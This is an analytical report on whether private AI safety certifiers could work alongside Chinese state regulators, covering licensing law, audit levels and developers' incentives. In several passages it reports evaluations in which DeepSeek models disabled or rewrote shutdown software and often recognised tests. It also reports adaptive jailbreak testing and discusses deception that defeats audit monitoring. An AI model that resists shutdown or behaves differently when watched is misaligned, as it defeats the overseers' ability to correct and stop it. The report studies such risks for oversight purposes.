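# Private AI safety certification and state-led AI oversight in China

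## Private certification and state oversight of AI in China

In private AI safety certification, a body independent of the developer examines an AI system, or how a company builds and runs it, and states in writing that it meets published requirements. In China the state does most of the checking itself. Its agencies write the rules for AI services, require many services to be assessed before launch, and decide which organisations may certify anything in the country. Whether a private certifier could work alongside them depends on Chinese law, on politics, and to a surprising degree on what each side means by "safety".

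### Certificates, tests and licences

Most of the vocabulary comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which writes standards such as ISO 9001 for quality management but does not issue certificates. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. In accreditation, a separate body examines the certifier and formally recognises that it works to international standards. This provides some check on certifiers, but accreditation is not compulsory, and a certifier without it may still be reputable.

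Under ISO's *Conformity assessment*, testing helps determine one or more characteristics of an object, and a certifier then declares that the object meets a requirement. For AI, such tests are usually called model evaluations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes safety evaluation as the assessment of a model's capabilities, vulnerabilities and potential impacts, and red teaming as a deliberate search for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. An evaluator might find that a model gives useful help with a cyberattack in four attempts out of a hundred, but someone has to write the criteria that determine whether four is too many. Weaknesses in this area are not limited to China. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries on their readiness to govern frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and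 the agents built on them), and found that most had institutions in place but were weaker on technical evaluation and verification.

A certifier gives an opinion, but a company that needs a licence breaks the law if it goes ahead without one. China's nearest equivalent to licensing for chatbots is a procedure called filing. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI rules by the lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026), explains that a generative AI service able to sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo an assessment and complete a filing or registration. The rule does not cover companies that only do research or use their models in-house.

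Electrical goods are the familiar example of private certification. William Henry Merrill Jr., a young engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago and then founded what became Underwriters Laboratories, now UL. He started the laboratory above a fire patrol station with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional associations of fire insurers, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of approved fittings and devices, which carried its label. Its 1901 charter provided for contracts with manufacturers under which it would recommend their appliances to insurance organisations, according to the encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The insurers' money gave the label its force, and they had good reason to want honest answers because they paid for the fires.

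### The Chinese authorities

A certifier of AI in China would have to reckon with at least these bodies:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator; it leads on generative AI services and runs the filing procedure.
- The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) registers companies and supervises markets, and the Certification and Accreditation Administration (CNCA) approves certification bodies.
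- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the technology industry and has its own research academy, CAICT.
- The Ministry of Public Security is the police ministry, with duties in network security as well.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency.
- TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including those for AI.

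China's regulatory agencies do not always work together. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a contest between the CAC, which dominated technology regulation from 2020 to 2022, and the NDRC, which then gained ground when the economy was weak and ChatGPT had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind. The rules on generative AI show the shift. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft that would have made developers ensure the truth and accuracy of all training data and outputs, which no developer could do. Scholars objected in public, companies lobbied quietly, and the version of July 2023 was milder, with the NDRC as its second signatory. Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in which Beijing tightens control when it feels technologically strong and loosens it when it feels weak. If they are right, a private certifier's reception would depend on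 when it applied.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In engineering, safety concerns harm that a system does to the people and things around it, mostly by accident, while security concerns harm that hostile people do to the system.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a paper from Wuhan University's school of cyber science, uses a self-driving car to show why a reviewer needs to consider both safety and security. Suppose the maker argues that the car has a safeguard for every hazard its engineers have identified. An attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that alters the car's perception thresholds. This security threat defeats the maker's safety argument. Zhao warns that if the review papers call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may ask only whether the hazard analysis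 is complete, and never request a threat model or evidence that the signature check works. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保), a word for protective security, for the rest. The proposal covers new papers, textbooks and engineering documents but not the names of laws and standards, so the official texts will stay ambiguous even if every engineer in China adopts it.

Foreign readers see those texts in translation, after a translator has chosen "safety", "security" or both. Singer and Sheehan translate the title of TC260's main document on generative AI as "Basic Security Requirements". *Translation Snapshot* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places the same document among "safety- and security-related" standards. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, first issued in 2024 and since revised to version 3.0, has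 "safety" in its title and "security" in its first principle.

Context sometimes shows what *anquan* means. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) examined a July 2024 decision in which the Communist Party's leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan*. The clause follows food and drug safety and biosafety in a passage on public safety, and the decision deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan therefore takes the clause to be about large-scale dangers to the public. In his view, an older official slogan, that AI must be *anquan*, reliable and controllable, seems to have been mainly about national security and sovereign control.

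In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) measured which words appear near "safety" or *anquan* more often than chance would predict in European, American and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible association, the top word was "health" (0.517) in the European texts, "robustness" (0.383) in the American ones and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese ones. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name, and that no technical adjustment will align their systems. Word counts are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. In the Chinese texts, "evaluation" (0.226) and "rights" or "interests" (0.225) score almost as high as "stability", and the association with "evaluation" is somewhat encouraging for certifiers. Guo and Zhang also concede that policy texts may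 differ from what officials do.

The ambiguity of *anquan* has already led to one disagreement. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a pledge described in its English version as being about "safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in it a surprising consensus with Western developers about safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) objects that ten of the signatories also contributed to a national standard that lists political risks first, and that they probably understood the pledge in the same spirit. Both readings could be true of the same company, since *anquan* work can include testing a model for dangerous capabilities and for forbidden opinions.

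### Why the two might not fit together

Any proposal for private certification in China faces three obstacles: the state's wish to keep control, differences over values, and the priority governments give to national security.

Beijing has political and economic reasons for keeping AI oversight in state hands. By the early 2020s, recommendation algorithms determined what news and entertainment hundreds of millions of people saw, and could displace the top stories that officials had approved. Singer and Sheehan trace the CAC's first algorithm rules to concern about this. The leadership also wants AI to feed economic growth (policy advisers often repeat that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security"), and it can relax or tighten a state regulator as the economy requires. The case for independent oversight starts with conflicts of interest. A developer has a motive to pass its own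 product, and so does a government that wants its national companies to win. An outsider with no stake in the result has less to lose by failing a model, though a Chinese official could fairly ask to whom that outsider would be accountable.

The difference over values is real but limited. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI names more than 30 risks, and several of them, such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, are familiar everywhere, according to CSET. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. Guo and Zhang read the Chinese policy texts as treating stability as a precondition for protecting the interests of society as a whole, and on that view a model that unsettles people is unsafe. China Media Project takes close to the opposite position, that AI is dangerous when it helps a government to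 shape public opinion. A model that refused a question about Taiwan would therefore pass an assessment based on the first view but be marked down in one based on the second.

Suspicion over national security is mutual. Singer and Sheehan write that some employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek have reportedly surrendered their passports because they have access to information that could count as state secrets. Officials with such concerns are unlikely to welcome a foreign inspector.

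For more than twenty years, the American certifier UL has run a joint venture in Suzhou, UL-CCIC, with the state-owned China Certification & Inspection Group. Its laboratory tested electronics for the American market with recognition from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator. The FCC's *Notice of Intent to Begin Proceedings to Withdraw Recognition* (2025) tentatively concluded that the Chinese state controls the venture, because it has the power to decide important matters there "whether or not exercised". It did not allege that any test was faulty. By early November 2025, the FCC had started formal proceedings against five other Chinese laboratories but had issued no order on UL-CCIC's, according to Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025).

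Ownership became much less important on 29 October 2026, when the FCC voted to bar all laboratories in China from testing US electronics from December 2028, on the ground that China denies reciprocal treatment to American laboratories. *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026) reports that 82% of electronics went through testing in China in 2025. The FCC's chair, Brendan Carr, argued that the laboratories see confidential product information months before a device goes on sale and could let insecure equipment through. In *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), Chinese experts interviewed for the state-run Global Times called the decision a further technology restriction that would raise costs for industry. Frontier AI will face at least as much resistance as phones and cameras.

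### Four forms of coexistence

"Working alongside the state" can mean several things, and they differ in how much they ask of Beijing.

Licensed certification is done inside China by a body that the Chinese authorities have approved. Foreign-funded bodies can qualify. UL announced that the CNCA had approved its Suzhou venture to issue China's green product certificate for coatings, wood-based panels and wood flooring, making it the first foreign-funded body to qualify, although these products are very different from frontier AI. A local partner helps. The *Amended and Restated Joint Venture Contract* (2022) between China Certification & Inspection Group and UL commits the state-owned side to helping the venture obtain approvals, permits and licences.

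A Chinese developer holds a certificate for use abroad, but only buyers or regulators outside China rely on it. The testing that UL's venture did in Suzhou for the American market is a close example, and it contributed to hundreds of equipment approvals. It also shows that this kind of certification is vulnerable, because the foreign regulator can stop accepting the results.

An outside rater can assess a model without anyone's cooperation, using public weights, public access or public documents, and publish a judgement. China Media Project did something similar on a tiny scale when it asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two answers contained praise for the government's work but no programmes; the third listed some programmes and also included official language. One question proves little about a model, but the test needed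 no permission and anyone can repeat it.

Mutual recognition means that two schemes accept each other's test results or certificates. Governments do this for product testing through treaties that recognise each other's laboratories. Accreditation bodies also do it among themselves, and DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* explains that members of their international forum must treat one another's certifiers as equivalent. As a Chinese precedent, the China Quality Certification Centre, or CQC (2024), reported talks on deepening a "one test, two certificates" model in an account of its cooperation with UL's commercial arm. Mutual recognition is the most demanding of the four forms because each side has to believe that the other's certificate covers the same property. Both sides would need a good deal of evidence for this if one certificate covered *anquan* and the other "safety".

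Suppose a hypothetical non-profit certifier based outside China wants to assess a hypothetical Chinese developer that runs a public chatbot at home and has customers abroad. The developer publishes the weights of some of its models, meaning the learned numbers that anyone can download to run the model, and keeps its strongest model private. The certifier could rate the published models without permission, but to examine the private one it would need access from the developer and perhaps official approval. A certificate for use abroad might be enough for a bank in Frankfurt. To show a hospital in Chengdu a certificate issued in China, the developer would need a certifier with Chinese approval. If the CAC and the certifier ever accepted each other's test results in their own assessments, they would have reached mutual recognition.

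## What the certificate would attest and why a developer would seek it

Before approaching the Chinese developer, the foreign certifier has to decide what its certificate would cover. It could examine the developer's published promises, one of its models, the way it manages risk, or the whole company. A more thorough certificate requires more access, and a customer who sees only the word "certified" will probably assume the most thorough kind.

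### Assessments that need no permission

The cheapest method is to score what developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will detect and contain catastrophic risks. It uses 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 54%, so the field being new explains only part of the low scores.

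A good score shows that a company has made definite promises in writing, but not that it keeps them. Stelling and colleagues recorded whether a commitment was present, without judging its quality. Some of the promises would also be hard to break, because most of the companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development.

Testing a model takes more work, but if the public can use the model, testing needs no permission either. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, put DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through 34 evaluations. It used the public API and received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software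 in 39% of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. A certifier could truthfully report either number, so a certificate based on such tests has to give the test conditions along with the result.

An outside rater could examine the Chinese developer's open-weight models more closely than most evaluators can examine the private models of American companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which a tester sends inputs and reads outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal activity. It reports that most outside evaluators of frontier AI get only black-box access. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its internals, retrain it, or strip out its safeguards to see what it can do. The rater would still know nothing of the developer's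 training data, incident records or internal test results.

A pass in either kind of test means that the testers did not find the danger they were looking for in that version of the model with the methods and time they had. Someone with more skill might find it. Models that recognise tests are also a growing problem. Fangcun warned that the DeepSeek model often appeared to recognise them, so it may behave differently in normal use.

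A model's safety also depends heavily on the software around it. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned from the Beijing safety organisation, compares the same model with and without additional guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI urges caution about these results, again because the model often recognised the test. The testers also tried to talk the model out of its safeguards, adapting their attacks as they went. Its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and the guardrails improved its robustness by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk.

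Guardrails of this kind run on the developer's servers and do not come with the download. A certificate for the hypothetical developer's public chatbot would therefore provide very little information about the same model on somebody else's computers. If the bank in Frankfurt wants to run the weights itself, it needs a certificate for the weights without guardrails or for its own installation.

### Certifying how the company is run

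ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. An auditor reads a company's policies and records, interviews staff, and checks that somebody is responsible for assessing risks and effects on people. The company must also review its own performance and correct problems. It selects the controls that apply to it from a list in the standard and must justify leaving any out. Certificates normally last three years, with annual surveillance audits. A companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the certifiers and covers matters such as their auditors' competence.

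To be certified, the developer has to open its offices and files to an auditor, though not necessarily its models. A pass means that the developer has an orderly way of managing AI within the scope printed on the certificate, which may be a single cloud service. The standard does not require the auditor to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon, and it sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. A company could therefore follow an exemplary process and still decide to release something reckless.

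Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024 and Anthropic in January 2025, and several Chinese cloud and AI companies advertise theirs. This certificate would be the easiest product for the hypothetical certifier to sell, because purchasing departments already know ISO certificates for quality and information security. But purchasers would learn little from it about loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

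### Checking whether a developer keeps its word

A developer's own safety framework gives a reviewer more specific things to check. DeepSeek published a summary of one on 3 December 2026, as the business journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and it sorts models into three tiers in each area:

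- An L1 model is less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer it as a service and publish its weights once it passes the applicable safety assessments.
- An L2 model equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but falls short of the best models that companies keep behind controlled access. It needs further analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and approval.
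- An L3 model equals or exceeds those best models. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if an assessment shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

A new ethics committee must approve the release of weights at L2 and above. It has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. For every model it plans to publish, DeepSeek also commits to testing without the guardrails of its own service.

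A reviewer could ask for the test records, the committee's minutes and the reasons for assigning a model to its tier, and compare their dates with the release date. A pass would mean that DeepSeek did what it said it would do. 刘 notes that it remains to be seen whether companies will follow their own rules when these conflict with commercial interests, so an outside reviewer would be useful.

A developer can keep its promises and still be held to a weak standard. DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the upper limit for L1 rises as the world's strongest open-weight model becomes more capable. Stelling and colleagues found the same approach in several Western frameworks and warned that it could let standards slip across the industry. Concordia AI judged V4 Pro 0813 less capable than the best open-weight models in every area of danger it tested. Under the new policy,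 this would probably have made it an L1 model, whose weights need no committee approval, despite its record with shutdown scripts. It would still have had to pass the safety assessments, and a reviewer would want to know how strict those are.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also points out that a reviewer who reads documents without testing the safeguards can see how they should work but not how they perform under attack. The forum acknowledges that, without common technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare. Two certifiers could review the same developer and reach different conclusions without either making a mistake.

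### Audits with confidential access

Brundage and colleagues propose a considerably more demanding check, which they call a frontier AI audit. Independent experts with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It looks at the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

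They have good reasons for insisting that the audit cover the whole company. An audit can be right about one model and still mislead people about the developer. This can happen through what they call "portfolio blindness", when the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. The danger is serious in the hypothetical case because the developer's published models are easy to examine and its strongest model is private. A certificate for the published models could improve the company's reputation without any evidence that its most dangerous product is safe.

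Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with the option to switch off safety filters; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
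| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of the models' workings; samples of logs; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
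| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They mention AAL-4 as a possible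 way to verify a US-China agreement on basic safety standards, which is closer to arms control than to product certification.

They want private organisations to do most of the auditing while governments set minimum requirements, supervise the auditors and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with the technology, and a Chinese regulator might well agree. They also argue that private auditing prevents any single institution from accumulating too much power over AI, but this argument is unlikely to appeal to the Chinese government.

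### What Chinese developers have promised and published

Chinese companies have signed several safety pledges. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, was one of them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three was among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues were able to score in 2025.

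Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed the December 2024 pledge through a state-backed industry alliance. Commentators dispute what the pledge means. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the signatories promised to assess models for safety before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A new version in July 2025 also covered the abuse of AI "in frontier fields", and five new companies signed it.

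The companies have published very little evidence that they keep these promises. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had a result available at or before launch. This count is a slightly unfair test of the pledge, because many of the models predate it and the companies promised to run assessments, not to publish them. Some do test in private. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek evaluated its models for self-replication and offensive cyber capabilities but did not publish the results, which means buyers cannot rely on them.

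Public ratings reflect this. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gave none of the three Chinese companies in its December 2025 AI Safety Index (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud) more than a D, though the highest grade for any developer was only a C+. DeepSeek has since published its risk policy and a commissioned evaluation, so its grade is out of date. The index rewards disclosure, so a developer could improve its grade considerably without making any model safer.

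In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no third-party testing of Chinese systems before deployment. This has partly changed. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, paid an outside organisation, Concordia AI, to test V4 Pro 0813 for catastrophic risks and accepted publication of the results, some of them embarrassing. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests itself. DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the outcome.

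The timing is less impressive. The report appeared more than three months after the model, if the digits in the model's name are its release date, as they are for V4.1 Flash-1017. Concordia AI describes its work as black-box API testing. That covers only part of AAL-1, in which the auditor also sees internal documents and interviews key staff.

American practice is also unsettled. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but at the time of the report it had named no partner and set no terms of access (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*).

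### Why a developer might pay

The strongest legal motive comes from Europe. The EU's AI Act places binding obligations on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can use a voluntary code of practice to show compliance. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for similar duties in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer and found that only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

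DeepSeek seems to have had European regulators in mind when it wrote its new policy, though the evidence is circumstantial. The policy covers nearly the same four types of catastrophic risk that Zhang and colleagues identify in the European code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The titles of both the policy and Concordia AI's report use the European term "systemic risk". Concordia AI was also one of 20 organisations that the European AI Office selected for a workshop on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators.

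It is unclear how much of this work a developer would do for other markets. Schwab and colleagues describe one argument that a company can cheaply give Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the expensive part, the model, stays the same. Others argue that the safety measures in the European code apply to the model itself, and that building a separate model for each market would cost too much. The second argument seems stronger for open weights, because even if a developer published a safer version for Germany, Germans could easily download the other one.

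Foreign buyers may want a certificate even where no law requires one, especially if they have to justify choosing a Chinese model. The Trump administration is considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese-developed models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026). A company that had to make this disclosure would want an independent report to attach. However, a certificate would not help if the objection were to the model's Chinese origin. The FCC did not need to find a faulty test before it acted against Chinese laboratories, and an American agency could treat a Chinese model the same way.

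Underwriters Laboratories gained its influence through insurers, and Brundage and colleagues hope insurers will play a similar role in AI by offering better terms to businesses that choose audited models. But the business using the model would pay the lower premium, so the developer would benefit only through extra sales. This incentive disappears if insurers exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues urge governments to either approve or reject insurers' requests for such exclusions. Investors have even less influence. Brundage and colleagues see them taking a growing interest in AI-related risks, but that falls short of refusing to invest in a developer without an audit.

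Outsiders will test an open-weight model whether or not its developer agrees, which gives the developer another reason to seek certification. I suspect this reason is underrated.

Fangcun did not ask for permission, and the headline was about safety gaps. A developer that commissions an audit normally learns of problems before publication and can correct factual errors and fix faults.

A developer would weigh these motives against the fee, the staff time and some duplication. It has to pass the state's own tests anyway, and the authorities are preparing more. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that they had started building a safety benchmark for concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. A private certifier would do better to concentrate on dangers like loss of control than to charge developers for repeating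 the state's tests.

The political risk is harder to estimate. Foreign governments could use a bad result as a reason to ban the model, and Chinese officials might ask why the developer had let a foreign organisation test it.

A rough calculation shows how much extra business would justify the expense. If *C* is the full cost of the certificate, *p* the probability of a political loss, *L* the size of that loss and *m* the yearly profit on one extra contract, the developer breaks even within a year when the number of extra contracts is

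*n* = (*C* + *pL*) / *m*

The figures that follow are illustrative, although the audit fees are in line with estimates by Brundage and colleagues. Suppose an AAL-1 audit costs $450,000 plus $150,000 of staff time, an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million plus $400,000 of staff time, and each extra foreign contract yields $100,000 in profit.

| Scenario | Expected cost | Extra contracts needed |
|---|---|---|
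| One AAL-1 audit | $600,000 | 6 |
| One AAL-1 audit and a repeat at half the cost for a new version | $900,000 | 9 |
| One AAL-1 audit and a 2% chance of losing $20 million | $1,000,000 | 10 |
| One AAL-2 audit | $1,400,000 | 14 |

These must be contracts that the developer would not have won without the certificate. If the certificate raises its success rate from 20% to 25% of bids, the developer must make 120 bids to gain six extra contracts. Even a small political risk can matter more than the fee. With $20 million at stake, a 3% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $600,000, as much as the whole AAL-1 audit costs.

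On these figures, a certificate makes sense for a developer that sells a hosted service to many foreign companies, particularly in Europe, and much less sense for one that earns its money at home. Much of the benefit of certifying published weights would go to the cloud companies that host them and charge for their use, so the certifier might do better to bill those companies.

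## Permission to certify in China

To audit and certify a developer in China, a foreign certifier needs an approved Chinese company, which can be its own subsidiary or a partner. The conditions for approval are fairly modest and mostly concern money, premises and staff. Filing its certification criteria with the authorities is harder, because criteria about cyberattacks or loss of control may count as matters of national security.

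### Getting a licence

The main law is the State Council's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Certification and Accreditation* (2023), which dates from 2003 and was last revised in July 2023. It applies to certification of products, services and management systems within Chinese territory. Under Article 9, no organisation or person may certify without approval from the CNCA, and an approved body must keep to the scope of its approval. In its public answer *Are certificates issued by unapproved foreign certification bodies valid in China?*, the Beijing Municipal Government states that a foreign body that certifies in China without approval breaks the law and that its certificates are not valid.

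Opening a representative office does not help. Article 12 limits such an office to promoting its parent's business. To certify, the applicant must meet the conditions in Article 10:

- legal personality, so a branch desk or an informal network of experts does not qualify
- fixed premises and the necessary facilities
- a management system that meets certification and accreditation requirements
- registered capital of at least 3 million yuan, a little over $400,000
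- ten or more full-time certification staff in the relevant field
- for product certification, the technical capacity to test the products

English translations give the staffing requirement as "more than 10" people. The Chinese phrase is 10名以上, which also appears in the *Administrative Measures for Certification Bodies* (2020). In Chinese legal usage, 以上 normally includes the number itself, so ten people should be enough.

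The CNCA must decide within 45 days of accepting an application and explain any refusal in writing. Article 11 also requires it to obtain the opinion of any other central department whose duties the application involves. The article names no departments, but for generative AI the obvious one is the CAC, the internet regulator. The CAC could therefore influence who certifies AI even though it does not issue the licence.

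In recent years the procedure has often been quicker than the law requires. In Announcement 28 (2022), SAMR promised to decide within 20 working days on applications from bodies that wanted to work in the state's own certification schemes. Applicants in other fields could choose to be approved on the spot if they gave a written commitment that they met the conditions.

That period may be ending, because SAMR published stricter rules for reviewing applications on 24 September 2026. *《认证机构资质许可审查通则》发布* (Yicai, 2026) reports that a certifier must now appoint a quality director and a person responsible for the quality of each project, and must have a minimum number of auditors. The rules also regulate site inspections and expert reviews in more detail. Existing certifiers have six months to adapt. *市场监管总局发布《认证机构资质许可审查通则》* (China National Radio, 2026) reports that SAMR also plans to repeal older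 rules. It is unclear whether on-the-spot approval will survive. Either way, a foreign applicant proposing to certify something as unfamiliar as frontier AI should expect a site visit.

China had about 1,190 approved certifiers in September 2026, so the licence is not rare. Officials check how certifiers use it. In 2025, the Shanghai market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局, 2025) found problems at 48 certification bodies during its annual inspections, which covered false certificates, missing steps and certification beyond the approved scope, among other things.

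### Writing rules for a new field

A licensed certifier still needs certification rules, which set out how it checks a company or product against a standard, who may do the checking, and when it must suspend or withdraw a certificate. The standard contains the requirements that the company or product must meet.

Under Article 17, the CNCA writes certification rules, together with other departments where their duties are involved. In a new field where no official rules exist, a certifier may write its own and file them with the CNCA. This is the most useful provision in the Regulations for a private AI safety certifier, because the CNCA does not appear to have issued certification rules for AI.

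The authorities have done some of the preparatory work. The State Administration for Market Regulation's (SAMR) *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) is the Chinese version of ISO/IEC 42001, so certifiers of management systems already have a national standard to check against. In May 2026, SAMR and the National Development and Reform Commission issued guidelines on measuring AI. Huanqiu's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for research on monitoring the internal state of AI systems, for reference datasets, and for work in 14 sectors, including medicine and transport. Better measurement would help certifiers, but the guidelines do not set out how to certify a model.

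CNCA Announcement 9 of 2025 sets the conditions for certifiers that write their own rules, and applies only to those that already hold the relevant approval. They must justify the project, draft the rules according to national standards, check them for compliance and submit them to reviewers who represent the interested parties. They must then file the full text within 30 days of publishing it, with a Chinese translation if it is in another language, and evaluate the results at least every two years. Certifiers evidently write many rules of their own, since the announcement gave extra time to any body with more than 200 sets already on file.

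Some of the conditions suit an AI safety certifier. A certifier's rules must not conflict with compulsory national standards, but the CNCA encourages criteria that go beyond them. A foreign certifier could therefore present its tests for loss of control as an addition to the Chinese requirements, without implying that those requirements are inadequate.

Certifiers also may not mix rules for products, services and management systems, which is awkward for the frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, because it deliberately examines the models and the company together. A licensed certifier would probably have to split such an audit into separate certificates, each with its own rules. The Regulations do not mention AI, so the categories below are only the most natural reading.

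| What the certificate covers | Probable category | What the certifier could check against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's risk management | Management system | GB/T 45081-2024 | The certificate reveals little about dangerous capabilities |
| The public chatbot | Service | A technical specification that the certifier selects or writes | The rules must not conflict with the state's own licensing requirements |
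| Downloadable weights | Product | A technical specification that the certifier selects or writes | It is unclear whether a file of numbers is a product, and the certifier needs its own testing capacity |

The choice of category matters because a certifier that works outside its approved field faces punishment, and its certificate has no evidentiary value.

Article 21 also makes it harder to certify AI, because a certifier must follow the steps in its rules without adding, shortening or omitting any. Fixed steps suit products such as electric kettles, but good red-teamers change their attacks as they learn how a model responds. The certifier could write this adaptation into the procedure, for example by requiring a team of a certain size to spend ten days on attacks of its own devising. Article 20 also requires the certifier to publish its rules. For tests on biological weapons, it would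 want to publish the method and the pass mark but keep the questions secret, and it would be wise to ask the CNCA beforehand whether that is acceptable.

### National security and the risk of takeover

Unless the CNCA coordinates the work, certifiers may not file rules that involve national security, political organisations, social customs, or ethnic and religious matters. This is the condition most likely to stop an AI safety certifier.

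Announcement 9 does not define "involve". On a narrow reading, the restriction covers certificates for products such as military equipment or secure government networks. On a broad reading, it covers any test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, which is much of what a frontier safety certifier does. Officials could easily adopt the broad reading, since the Chinese term for national security, *guojia anquan*, contains *anquan*, the word used in the titles of the AI standards. The restriction would apply more directly to rules on how a chatbot answers political or religious questions.

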